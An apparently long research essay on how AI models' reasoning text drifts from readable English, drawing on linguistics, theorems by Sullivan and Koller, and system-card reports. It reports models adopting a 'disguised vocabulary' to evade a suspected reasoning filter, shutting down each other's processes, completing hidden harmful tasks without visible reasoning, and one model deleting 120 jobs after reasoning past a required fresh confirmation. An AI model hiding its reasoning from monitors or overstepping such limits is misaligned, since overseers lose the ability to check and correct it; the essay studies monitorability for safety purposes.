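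Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) provide more direct experimental evidence in *Drift as a Driver of Language Change*. They taught people a tiny language with two nouns and two plural markers, and varied how often each noun occurred. Participants were more likely to settle on a single marker for the rarer noun, and chance alone was enough to explain the difference.

Selection sometimes saves effort, but not always. Guerrero Montero and colleagues found that when the regular past tense repeats a consonant, as in "quitted", ease of pronunciation tends to outweigh grammatical regularity. But they also detected the effect of official spelling reforms on Spanish words in the 18th and 19th centuries. Newberry and colleagues think "dove" gained on "dived" because cars made people say "drove" more often. A steady rise in a form therefore shows that something favors it, but not that it takes less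 effort.

A change that starts by chance can also lead to selection. English speakers once said "Say they?" and "They say not" instead of "Do they say?" and "They don't say". Newberry and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason "do" spread in questions, but they could for negative statements and commands, where it spread later and faster. They suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then preferred it elsewhere for consistency.

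### A measure of distance from human language

How much of this applies to models matters for safety. Julian H, RohanS and colleagues point out in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* that monitoring reasoning text can be a core pillar of AI safety only if further progress doesn't badly degrade it. Sullivan and Koller try to settle mathematically whether training on answers lets language drift without limit.

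They define drift as a distance between two sets of probabilities, those with which people would write each combination of reasoning text and answer, and those with which the model does. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one question it is the sum, over everything that could be written, of

P(people write it) × log [P(people write it) ÷ P(model writes it)]

and drift is the average over questions. Suppose that people asked about the boxes of pens write "so there are 24 pens" half the time and "that makes 24 pens" the other half. If a model writes the first 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, its drift in bits is 0.5 × log₂(50/90) + 0.5 × log₂(50/10) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74. Here are some other models:

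| "So there are 24 pens" | "That makes 24 pens" | Gibberish | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.74 bits |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 2.33 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | Infinite |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 1 bit |

This measure weights each term by its human probability, so the distance depends on how rarely the model writes the things people write. Gibberish increases the distance only by leaving less probability for human text. A model that writes gibberish half the time and otherwise matches human text has drifted by one bit, while a model that always writes the same clear sentence has drifted infinitely far. The measure therefore detects lost variety at least as readily as lost legibility, so a theorem showing that this distance grows does not necessarily show that the text becomes less legible.

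### The three theorems

The first theorem is that training on answers permits unlimited drift. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller mix the starting model with an imaginary one that writes the reasoning text people are least likely to write, then always gives the right answer. Suppose the starting model is right 20 percent of the time. A half-and-half mixture is right 60 percent of the time, and a mixture with nine parts of the imaginary model is right 92 percent of the time. Accuracy never falls as the imaginary model's share grows, and the proof requires nothing more of a training run. In the nine-to-one mixture, every ordinary text is a tenth as probable as it was in the starting model, which adds about 3.3 bits of drift. A mixture of 999 parts to one adds about 10 bits, and larger shares of the imaginary model add more, without limit.

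The argument is sound, but it would still hold if the imaginary model always wrote the same clear textbook solution, because everything else people write would become rarer in its output. It also doesn't show whether a real training method would follow such a path.

The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning can't cause unlimited drift. Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each example. If a text makes up half of the examples and its probability falls toward zero, the loss rises without limit, which can't happen in a run whose loss never rises. If the loss starts at 3 bits, the text can contribute at most 3 bits to the average. Minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability is then at most 6, so the probability can't fall below 1 in 64.

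That protects common texts, but for a text that makes up a thousandth of the examples, the same calculation gives a minimum probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The limit also depends on what the examples are like, since a model fine-tuned on strange text will write strange text. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a fine-tuned model can drift further than a particular reward-trained one.

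The third theorem has the most worrying interpretation, which is that any limit on drift also limits the reward. The best possible model always gives the right answer. People don't, so a model that never makes their mistakes is infinitely far from them. Any model within a finite distance must still make some mistakes, and it could earn more by making fewer and moving further away. Suppose people get a question right 80 percent of the time, and the model uses exactly their wording:

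| Model's correct answers | Drift |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.06 bits |
| 99% | 0.62 bits |
| 99.9% | 1.27 bits |
| 100% | Infinite |

In this example, the model's reasoning keeps the same wording, and the model has drifted only by being right more often. Sullivan and Koller grant that a change in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but they argue that this is still language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model with humanlike reasoning would have to follow a mistaken argument with a correct answer, so the argument could no longer mean the same thing to the model as it does to people.

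Something like language drift can happen in reasoning text. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* studies models that learned chess. When a model had first learned to predict the best move directly, reinforcement learning led to reasoning that didn't match the move it chose. A model that had first learned from sequences of several moves gave reasoning that matched its move, and it played about as well as the other model.

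But Sullivan and Koller overlook that a model can also be right where people are wrong by writing a correct argument in plain English. A proof that nobody had thought of before is extremely improbable as human text, but a mathematician may still be able to read it. So the theorem doesn't support their conclusion that developers can't make reasoning text easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest problems. Keeping text readable may well reduce performance, but it would take experiments to find out by how much. They also say they don't know how steep the trade-off is, and in the table above, going from 80 to 90 percent loses almost nothing.

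### Thirty training runs

Sullivan and Koller also point out that permitting drift is different from causing it. They cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, and they hypothesize that drift comes with new abilities. If a model can already solve a problem sometimes, training only has to make those solutions more frequent, and the wording can stay the same. But if the model has to find a new way to solve the problem, it may also start writing differently.

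They tested this on the same 30 runs, in which sibling models read each other's text on school word problems. The models were small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For the main comparison, Sullivan and Koller cut each reasoning text off at ten points, from the start to 90 percent of the way through, much as Roytburg and colleagues had done. Three other small models read each piece and guessed which answer, right or wrong, the writer had given. These readers didn't see the question, so they had to rely on the text.

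| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility after reinforcement learning, relative to fine-tuning | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, with runs matched for accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same kind, relative to fine-tuning | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

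Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61 percent of the problems, but it lost credit for many of them because it continued past its answer and invented another problem. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve only 8 and 3 percent, so they had to learn much more. As the hypothesis predicts, their text became less legible than that of their fine-tuned counterparts, while Qwen's did not. Matching the runs for accuracy, as in the fourth row of figures, didn't remove the difference. This check matters because Llama and Gemma did better after fine-tuning, and readers might have found competent text easier to follow.

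The effect is probably small. Each legibility figure is the area under a ten-point curve. The figures probably sum the differences across the points, since Qwen's +0.56 would be implausibly large as an average. If so, Llama's −0.24 means that readers guessed its answer about 2 or 3 percentage points less often on average. The gap would be larger near the end of the text, since readers can't guess much from the beginning.

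The measure also depends on where a writer puts the important numbers. A text with its last calculation at the end will score low even if every sentence is clear. With three models, we also cannot be sure that the novelty of the task explains the differences in drift, because Qwen was also the largest model and by far the best at math. The task was hardest for Gemma, yet Gemma drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for training to change it much. That is reasonable, but it means the hypothesis now predicts the most drift on tasks of moderate difficulty, which they would have to test separately.

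Shortening apparently does not explain why the text became harder to follow. Training cut off every attempt at 256 tokens but did not otherwise reward brevity, and many of the samples that Sullivan and Koller print are longer after reinforcement learning. In one problem, John buys two pairs of shoes for each of his three children at $60 a pair, and the model has to find the total. The fine-tuned Llama answers in two short lines, while the reward-trained one uses more than four times as many words, with phrases such as "the total cost of shoes for John's 6 pairs of shoes".

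Other changes don't affect the length. When Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, the reward-trained Llama writes "2 - 25 = 23", which is as long as the correct "25 - 2 = 23". It seems to put the numbers in the order they appear in the problem. Elsewhere it turns "6 more than 38" into 6 + 38, where the order doesn't affect the result. The reward-trained Gemma writes that Lily has 100 friends in total when she has 50, but still gets the right answer for Lily and Amy together.

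These are selected examples, and the fine-tuned Gemma also produced an absurd one, "10 - 15 = 5". But they fit the idea that language can drift without saving effort. The reasoning text was also more than filler, since the original answer became much less probable when Sullivan and Koller replaced the text with one of similar length from another problem.

### How training can reinforce a useless word

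Some released models, especially OpenAI's, repeatedly use words that seem irrelevant to the argument. *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, a forum post whose author calls it speculative, suggests that this happens because the reward depends on the answer but training reinforces the entire text, including useless words.

This is true of correct attempts, but training also makes everything in a wrong attempt less probable. Under R1-Zero's scoring, with 4 of 16 attempts correct, each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose that the word "lantern" appears in four of the 16 attempts and has no effect on the answer:

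| Correct attempts among the four with "lantern" | Chance of this | Total score for "lantern" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | −2.31 |
| 1 | 48% | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | +2.31 |
| 3 | 3% | +4.62 |
| 4 | 0.05% | +6.93 |

A useless word's average score is zero, with as much blame as credit, so reinforcing the whole text doesn't by itself make such words more common. With this scoring, the scores within a group always add up to zero, however many attempts succeed. Earning more reward as training goes on therefore doesn't strengthen strange words either, contrary to the post's claim.

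A word can still spread by chance. The total in the table is usually not zero on any one question, and these random pushes accumulate. In the village, a form's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share, so one used 1 percent of the time has a 1 percent chance. If training worked the same way, most useless words would die out. But if a model began with 1,000 of them, each at 1 percent, about ten would take over. We couldn't predict which ten, and another run would end up with a different set. The Llama and Gemma runs were poorly legible to each other, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

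A useless word can also become more common because it tends to appear near a useful step. Suppose "lantern" often comes just before the model checks its arithmetic, and checking often turns a wrong answer into a right one. Attempts containing "lantern" will then succeed more often than the rest, so training will reinforce both the word and the check. The word will keep spreading until the model has produced enough checks without "lantern", or enough uses of "lantern" without a check, for training to separate their effects.

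A length penalty selects only very weakly against words like DeepSeek-V3.2's "Dg". This resembles the case of "knit", where selection was probably present but too weak to detect.

A change that began by accident may later become necessary, as "do" did in English questions. The same weights produce and process "lantern", so the model may learn to start its check only after the word appears. Deleting "lantern" would then make the model worse, even though the word was useless when it first spread. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, mentions leftover tokens with no function as one possible explanation of unreadable passages in released models, but also found that models did much worse without those passages. That result counts against the idea that the passages are useless now, but it doesn't show how they arose.

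### Is compression the better explanation?

The main rival explanation is that developers penalize length and models respond by packing more into each token. Clark and colleagues showed that a penalty does cause some omission. But if compression were the main source of strange text, stronger penalties should produce more of it. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* looked for damage from length penalties by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on math problems with penalties of different sizes. The model showed no sign of collapse, and its accuracy held up on AIME 2025, a newer edition of the math competition. The accuracy check used only one attempt per problem, so it could have missed a moderate loss, and a model can drift into terse, private language without collapsing.

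An informal test of Qwen models used entropy to measure how evenly they use their vocabulary. A text that uses four words equally often has an entropy of 2 bits per word, and one that uses only two equally often has 1 bit. In its reasoning text, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning scored about 0.7 bits lower than an instruction-trained version told to think before answering. One would expect a higher score, not a lower one, if the training had led the model to put as much information as possible into each token.

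This is weak evidence against compression. Counting words regardless of order can't distinguish a surprising sequence of common words from a predictable one, so telegraph codes that used ordinary words would have looked unremarkable on such a test. Training might also strip out varied but unneeded wording first and only later compress what is left. Entropy would then fall and rise again, and detecting that pattern would require copies of the model saved throughout training.

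Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning text a more faithful and informative guide to what the model is doing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* compared several families of models and found that this can happen in the early stages of training on answers. The improvement depended strongly on the training data, especially on having varied problems and data that taught the model to follow instructions. The drift that Sullivan and Koller found may therefore have depended partly on their narrow training set of school word problems.

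### Telling compression from drift

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training perhaps ten copies of one model with a length penalty and ten without, and saving each copy at regular intervals. They could then track each odd expression through training, as Newberry and colleagues tracked "snuck" through two centuries.

| What to look at | If the change saves effort | If it is luck |
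|---|---|---|
| Tokens, compared with a plain rewrite | Fewer | The same or more |
| Effect of a larger length penalty | The change comes sooner and goes further | Little or none |
| Separate runs | All become shorter | They change in different directions |
| Expressions that change most | Common ones, where the savings add up | Rare ones, where a few successes can tip the balance |
| Course of the change | A steady rise | Rises and falls |

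A comparison between runs should start with length and then turn to word choice. Two runs might both replace a long file name with a single token, one using "rain" and the other "stone". Both replacements would save effort, even though the words differ.

A steady rise in an expression's use is evidence that something favors it, but the cause could be the extra computation a longer text provides, or a useful step that happens to accompany the expression. Researchers can tell whether the benefit is brevity only by counting tokens. They should also fix the intervals in advance, since Karjus and colleagues found that the choice of periods can change which verbs seem to be under selection.

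Researchers could also use saved copies of the model to test whether a word was ever useless. They could delete the word from the reasoning of an early copy and a late one, then let each copy finish the problem. If the deletion lowers accuracy only in the late copy, the word spread before the model came to depend on it. If it lowers accuracy in both, the word was useful all along, even if it looks odd.

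## What the reasoning text of released models shows

Outsiders can't rerun the training of a commercial model, so they have to judge its reasoning text from what developers publish, which is mostly short excerpts and summary scores. The excerpts are usually published because someone found them strange, so we can't infer from them how common such text is.

One of the most detailed accounts is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June with different safeguards. Anthropic found the model's reasoning text somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. The difficult parts were mostly telegraphic or full of jargon, and rarely, almost completely illegible.

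### A card puzzle

Anthropic had other Claude models summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, and researchers reviewed the summaries. In a few kinds of task, long reasoning texts filled with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The worst case was a card puzzle near the end of training, where most of the long reasoning texts began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible.

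Anthropic printed an extreme passage from one of these attempts, without its readable beginning. That puts the reader in the position of the overhearers who joined the tangram game in round three. The passage looks hopeless at first, but the rules of solitaire are a partial key. The puzzle seems to be a relative of FreeCell, in which players build columns of cards in descending order and alternating colors, and can park single cards in a few spare cells. On that assumption, some fragments can be decoded:

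| Fragment | Probable meaning | Kind of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL" | The eight of hearts would have to go into a cell, but the cells are full | Omission |
| "K♣→t2-⟸-t2-dug" | Moving the king of clubs to column 2 requires clearing column 2 first | Private code |
| "chunk-cap-=-1" | Only one card can move at a time | Private code |
| "9♥-drains-to-10♠" | The nine of hearts leaves its cell and goes onto the ten of spades | Shifted meaning |
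| "J♦-THE-NEW-CANCER" | The jack of diamonds is now the card that blocks everything | Shifted meaning |
| "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH" | Nothing that helps solve the puzzle | Empty text |

The rules of FreeCell support some of these readings. The number of cards a player can move together is normally one more than the number of empty cells. The model lists three cards, writes "FULL", and then gives the "cap" as 1. The puzzle therefore evidently has three cells, and "cap" is the number of cards that can move together. Elsewhere the model lists four cards that would need a cell at the same time, writes "FOUR" and adds four skull emojis. The first skull apparently marks a dead end, and the other three add no information.

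So the passage does contain reasoning. The model searches for an order of moves in which no more than three cards need a cell at once. It rejects one order and tries another. It also writes a numbered timeline in which the six of spades is in a cell, the nine of hearts joins it, and the four of clubs fills the last one. The next step needs a free cell, so that order fails too. A reader would need the layout of the cards to check whether this is right.

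Only some of these strange features could save effort. The model drops articles, pronouns and most verbs, as expected under a length penalty. But it also puts hyphens between its words, which probably makes the text longer, because in most token vocabularies a word and the space before it form a single token, while a hyphen often takes its own token. The extra skulls and the German "verdammt" ("damn") don't shorten the text either. They may be part of another change. Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5 had more abrupt outbursts of frustration during training than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8.

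Mythos 5 typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or answered a person, so it could still write ordinary English. It seems to have used one register for reasoning and another for communicating with others. Readers therefore can't infer from a clear answer that the reasoning behind it was also clear.

### Milder cases, and what tests found

Most of what Anthropic describes is much milder. In one test, Mythos 5 was investigating apparent tampering with its experiment files and wrote "the .bak证明 original dead=7", which means that the backup file (".bak") proves ("证明") that the original list contained seven dead features. It is hard to read mainly because it leaves words out. The Chinese word is a code only to readers who don't know Chinese, and it replaces one short English word, so it saves little or nothing. The occasional Chinese in DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning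 is similar in this respect.

Anthropic ran about 2,900 simulated sessions with each model and had another Claude model score the transcripts on several dozen qualities. Mythos 5 scored clearly worse than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 on "illegible thinking", meaning reasoning text that is unlike human writing and difficult to follow. On unfaithful thinking, where the reasoning would mislead a reader about the answer or the answer would mislead a reader about the reasoning, it scored about the same as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and much better than Sonnet 4.6. Legibility had become worse without a matching loss of faithfulness, which is another reason to measure them separately.

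The judge in these sessions was itself a Claude model. If models from the same family can easily read each other's shorthand, the scores may understate how hard the text is for people.

In another test, Anthropic gave models math and physics questions with only a few known solution methods, and checked whether the reasoning text mentioned one of them. Mythos 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models. So its denser style had not removed the main steps, or at least another model could still find them.

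The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was more worried and expected Mythos 5 to be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. One reason, unrelated to legibility, was that the model could often complete both its assigned task and a hidden harmful one without any reasoning text. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but judged it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier.

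The institute also told models to change their reasoning text in specific ways, for example by avoiding certain words. Mythos 5 followed these instructions 64 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Mythos Preview and 30 percent for Opus 4.8. A model with this much control could disguise its reasoning if it had a motive.

During internal use at Anthropic, several copies of Mythos 5 working on math problems were once accidentally given the same files and resource limits, and they began to shut down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Hiding meaning from outsiders is also the motive behind Halliday's anti-languages. Theories of saved effort wouldn't predict this behavior, because it came from the situation and not from a length penalty.

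### Later Claude models

The dense notation did not get worse with every release. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a similar review of about 1.5 million training episodes. The reviewers did not find the drift into illegible notation they had seen in Mythos 5. The closest cases were single characters from a foreign script in otherwise coherent reasoning. Early users also noticed occasional "glitchy" sequences, often brief switches of language. In the simulated sessions, Opus 5 still scored higher than Opus 4.8 for illegible thinking, but its reasoning was more faithful.

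Two excerpts from Opus 5 show more ordinary reasoning. In the first, the model has been reminded to get fresh confirmation from the user before deleting any data. It writes, in mostly complete sentences, that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" already counts as confirmation. Then it writes "120 confirmed. Delete." and deletes 120 jobs. If a length penalty removes reasons before results, we would expect the opposite pattern, since the model spelled out the reason and shortened the result. But Anthropic chose the excerpt to show how the model justified itself, so it isn't evidence of how often Opus 5 leaves its reasons out.

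In the second excerpt, Opus 5 estimates the chance that a program will compile. It repeatedly settles on 0.85, then answers 0.82 without explaining the change, so the reasoning text doesn't account for the answer even though it is in plain English and easy to follow.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again two versions of one model, reports that illegible thinking was slightly more common than in Opus 5 but less common than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. The new model, released within three months of Mythos 5, also outperformed it on most tests of ability. Greater ability evidently doesn't require text like the card-puzzle passage. The scores don't show what changed in training to make the reasoning easier to read.

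Roytburg and colleagues ranked models by how much their reasoning text helped weaker models. Very accurate models appeared near both the top and the bottom, which supports the same conclusion. GPT-OSS-120B ranked low even though it rarely repeated itself, so omission is a more likely reason than empty text. However, the experiment didn't test for particular kinds of opacity.

### o3 and its successors

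Among released models, OpenAI's o3 (2025) probably produces the strangest reasoning text. It includes strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A few words come up constantly, among them "overshadow", "marinade" and "illusions".

Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared how often these words appear in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning. At that rate, a word that appears once in ten million words on the web would appear six times in every thousand. The odd words were also more frequent when o3 answered difficult science questions than when the researchers tested it for scheming, so they can't be mainly a reaction to tests of its honesty.

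Later work found that o3's reasoning was already unlike ordinary English before safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. Familiar words had new meanings, such as "Watchers" for whoever or whatever would grade the answer. In alignment tests, "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per thousand tokens. It may refer to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, but a reader would have to infer that from many uses.

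According to Schoen, training for capability produced o3's shifts in meaning, and safety training then produced most of its long repetitions, even though the safety training included fine-tuning on reasoning texts. Both he and his critics had expected otherwise. In one published passage, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. If Schoen is right, the shifts in meaning and most of the repetitions came from different stages of training, and a remedy for one might not help with the other.

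It is less clear whether o3's odd words serve a function when they appear singly. When people put them into an ordinary prompt, OpenAI's models give answers that seem confused, which suggests the words have no settled meaning. Schoen rejects this test because a model may treat a user's message differently from its own reasoning. The objection is reasonable, because a word such as "punk" could have a special meaning in a model's reasoning and still keep its usual meaning in a user's message.

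Some of this vocabulary persisted in OpenAI's next models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that includes words such as "marinade" and "illusions". Two texts by GPT-5.2 in an OpenAI paper contain none of these words, but that is far too few texts to establish a trend.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, had a different oddity. Apollo Research measured how much of its reasoning was in non-Latin scripts:

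| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | In a text of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, a test version | 0.012% | 12 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 550 |

The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and someone with a dictionary could read those. They became more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop, which pressure to be brief would not explain. The association with loops suggests that the foreign words are partly a symptom of reasoning that has gone wrong.

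### A comparison of 14 models

Single excerpts can't show whether o3 is unusual, so it is more useful to compare many models in the same way. Jose, whose 2025 study raised the possibility that some tokens are leftovers with no function, gave 14 reasoning models difficult science questions. A language model then graded each reasoning text from 1 (fully legible) to 9 (completely illegible).

Many of the models produced some illegible reasoning and then gave a perfectly readable answer, just as Mythos 5 did later. The Claude models were the exception. Legibility was also worse on harder questions. Some of the averages were:

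| Model | How developers trained its reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on human solutions | 4.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning on readable examples, and reinforcement learning | 4.30 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 3.78 |
| Smaller models trained to imitate R1 | Fine-tuning on R1's texts | About 3.3 |

The smaller models wrote more legibly than the model they had learned from. DeepSeek-AI removed messy texts from the examples it trained them on, which may be enough to explain the difference. The difference also fits the expectation that a new learner does not pick up its teacher's rarer oddities.

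Jose then tested whether the illegible passages mattered. When models had to answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 percent. But when a model tried the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more likely to be right.

These results are compatible because a model can depend on illegible text without benefiting from its illegibility. In one attempt, an illegible passage may contain a number or decision that the rest of the reasoning depends on, so removing it harms performance. In another attempt, the model can write the same thing in plain English and do just as well. If the decoding of the card-puzzle passage above is right, deleting the passage would lose the timeline, but the model could have written the same timeline without skulls.

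Some people doubt the DeepSeek scores. The blogger nostalgebraist, who has used R1 a great deal, finds its reasoning usually quite legible and nothing like o3's. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned R1 partly to reduce the language mixing in R1-Zero's reasoning, yet the two models' scores differ by only 0.29. Either the fine-tuning did very little or the score doesn't reflect much of what it changed.

One proposed explanation for Jose's result was that the companies hosting the models had run them badly. Schoen says Jose's reply showed that this didn't fully explain it. Another pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, read hundreds of reasoning texts from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, partly to try to reproduce Jose's result, and didn't find unintelligible text that seemed to arise naturally. But someone reading a few hundred texts on assorted questions could easily miss unintelligible text that appears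 mainly on the hardest ones.

Emmons and colleagues reported near-perfect legibility scores for five models from 2025. These scores are hard to compare with Jose's because they use a different scale and cover only problems that the models had solved.

### What saves tokens and what doesn't

The published cases look different once we ask which of them could have come from a length penalty:

| Kind of opacity | Examples | Does it save tokens? |
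|---|---|---|
| Omission | Mythos 5's missing verbs and articles | Usually |
| Private code | Mythos 5's arrows and "cap"; foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex | The arrows probably do; the foreign words often don't |
| Shifted meaning | "Watchers" in o3; "drains" in Mythos 5 | Sometimes, if the word replaces a phrase |
| Empty text | o3's loops; Mythos 5's extra skulls | Never |

In o3's reasoning text, "watchers" might replace something like "the people or programs that will grade this", which would save several tokens each time. "Grader" would save as many and is much clearer, so a length penalty could explain why o3 uses one short word for the idea, but it can't explain why that word is an obscure one.

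So the most alarming passages are not the most compressed ones. If developers dropped length penalties, they would remove one cause of missing words but would not affect o3's loops.

### Is this what happens by default?

Schoen, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn have argued about what happens when developers reward correct answers but do nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Schoen expects words to change meaning substantially, but he does not expect models to invent a new language from scratch. He doesn't treat o3's loops as typical. The closest human comparison he makes is to hurried personal notes.

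He relies mainly on o3 before its safety training, since the shifts in meaning had already appeared by then. He also cites R1-Zero and Meta's report on its Code World Model, an open model for programming. Meta found that gibberish usually became rarer early in reinforcement learning because it tended to lower the reward. It could increase again later when some attempts containing gibberish succeeded, especially on long software tasks. Meta's report is independent evidence that training can reinforce unreadable text.

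The critics think o3 is an outlier. By nostalgebraist's account, models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other developers write reasoning much closer to ordinary English. Some are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, the text a model starts from matters a great deal, because reinforcement learning is likely to keep a model reasoning in readable English if it already does so. OpenAI's models also have verbal habits outside their reasoning. One version of GPT-5.2 repeatedly announces, in nearly the same words, how it will handle a tense conversation.

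1a3orn adds that o3's successors shouldn't count as separate cases, because if OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's reasoning, "marinade" would have carried over. 1a3orn also suspected at first that people were showing only the strangest text in a thousand, but dropped that suspicion after seeing how often the odd words appeared. Even so, 1a3orn considers new jargon far from a new language.

Claude was once important evidence for the critics because its reasoning stayed readable even though Anthropic said it had stopped directly rewarding the reasoning's form from Claude 4.5 onward. It later emerged that technical errors had exposed some reasoning to graders in several models, including Mythos 5. Schoen thinks this kind of pressure kept the text readable. In reply, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's safety training of o3, the best-documented attempt to shape reasoning directly, made o3's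 reasoning less readable, so we can't assume that accidental exposure made Claude's more readable.

The June system card adds a case that neither side had when making most of these arguments. Earlier, nostalgebraist said it would be surprising if Claude ever became as illegible as o3, but it did in at least one training environment. So OpenAI is not the only developer whose models drift this far. But Anthropic found the problem in only a few environments, and it had mostly disappeared in Opus 5, which fits the view that the details of training matter more than any general tendency. The passage is also closer to dense jargon than to a new language, as 1a3orn would expect.

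Both sides can explain almost everything in the record:

| Observation | If meanings shift by default | If o3 is an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| o3's words have new senses | Nothing kept its language in place | It had a poor starting point or faulty training |
| GPT-5 uses some of the same words | The same pressures acted again | It learned them from o3's text |
| Most other models are readable | Their developers kept them readable | They started from readable reasoning |
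| Opus 5 lacks Mythos 5's notation | Anthropic may have added a safeguard | Anthropic may have fixed a flaw |

Schoen objects that his critics explain every illegible model by a new mistake in its training, and they object that he explains every legible model by a hidden measure that nobody can check. Neither explanation can be disproved without more information.

For most commercial models, developers don't publish all the information outsiders would need: which reasoning texts were used as examples before reinforcement learning, whether anything that affected the reward had access to the reasoning, and whether long texts received less reward. If we knew what a model's language was like at the start and what had influenced it since, it would matter less whether the finished model looks strange.

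Small open experiments avoid the problem, but their results may not apply to large models. In Sullivan and Koller's runs, two of three small models became less legible than their fine-tuned counterparts, which doesn't strongly support either side. A developer could run a better test by starting two large training runs from the same readable model. One run would reward only answers, with no length penalty and no access to the reasoning, and the other would add a measure to keep the text readable. If Schoen is right, words will change their meaning in the first run even though the model started out readable. If words keep their ordinary meanings through long training on varied and difficult tasks, the critics are right about the starting point.

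## What keeps a language readable, and what that costs in training

Human languages keep changing, but most remain readable to the people who need them. Several forces hold them in place, and each has a rough counterpart in training:

| Force | How it works | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Written standards | An authority fixes words and their meanings | A reward for approved wording, such as keeping to one language |
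| Readers who fail to understand | The writer has to explain again | A reward that depends on whether another model can use the text |
| Children and adult learners | They drop or regularize what they can't learn | Regularly retraining an earlier copy of the model on selected text |

Reinforcement learning on answers includes none of these measures unless a developer adds them.

### Standards that fix words and meanings

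People can ignore a dictionary or a style guide. A controlled language is stricter. It is a version of an ordinary language with a limited vocabulary and firm rules, for situations where a misreading could be costly. The aerospace industry developed ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English for maintenance manuals, because many mechanics read English as a second language. Its dictionary has roughly 900 approved words, nearly all with one meaning and one part of speech, and writers can add the technical names they need. Some of its rules address kinds of opacity that also appear in reasoning text:

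| Rule | Breaks the rule | Follows the rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning per word | Follow the instructions | Obey the instructions | Shifted meaning ("follow" may only mean "come after") |
| Keep the articles | Remove cover and clean filter | Remove the cover and clean the filter | Omission |
| At most three nouns in a row | Fuel pump pressure sensor cover | The cover of the pressure sensor on the fuel pump | Noun stacks that only insiders can group |

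In 1996, Chervak, Drury and Ouellette tested aircraft mechanics on ordinary and simplified work cards. Simplifying the cards reduced comprehension errors, mainly for difficult cards and for mechanics who weren't native English speakers.

Air traffic control standardizes whole phrases. At Tenerife in 1977, a co-pilot radioed that his plane was "now at takeoff" as it began to roll. The controller thought the plane was waiting in position. It hit another plane, and 583 people died. Pilots and controllers now say "takeoff" only when a controller gives or cancels permission to take off, and say "departure" at other times. Pilots also repeat important instructions so that the controller can catch mistakes. The evidence for these phrases comes mostly from accidents rather than experiments.

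Sullivan and Koller mention that users frustrated with dense AI prose share instructions telling a model to write only in Simplified Technical English, but they don't report how well this works. A developer could go further and reward reasoning text for using approved words. But a program that checks vocabulary would accept "costs" even when the writer meant "holds", so it would catch private codes more easily than shifted meanings.

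### DeepSeek's reward for one language

The best-documented standard for reasoning text is much simpler. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to a starting model that had learned from both. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language:

language reward = words in the intended language ÷ all words

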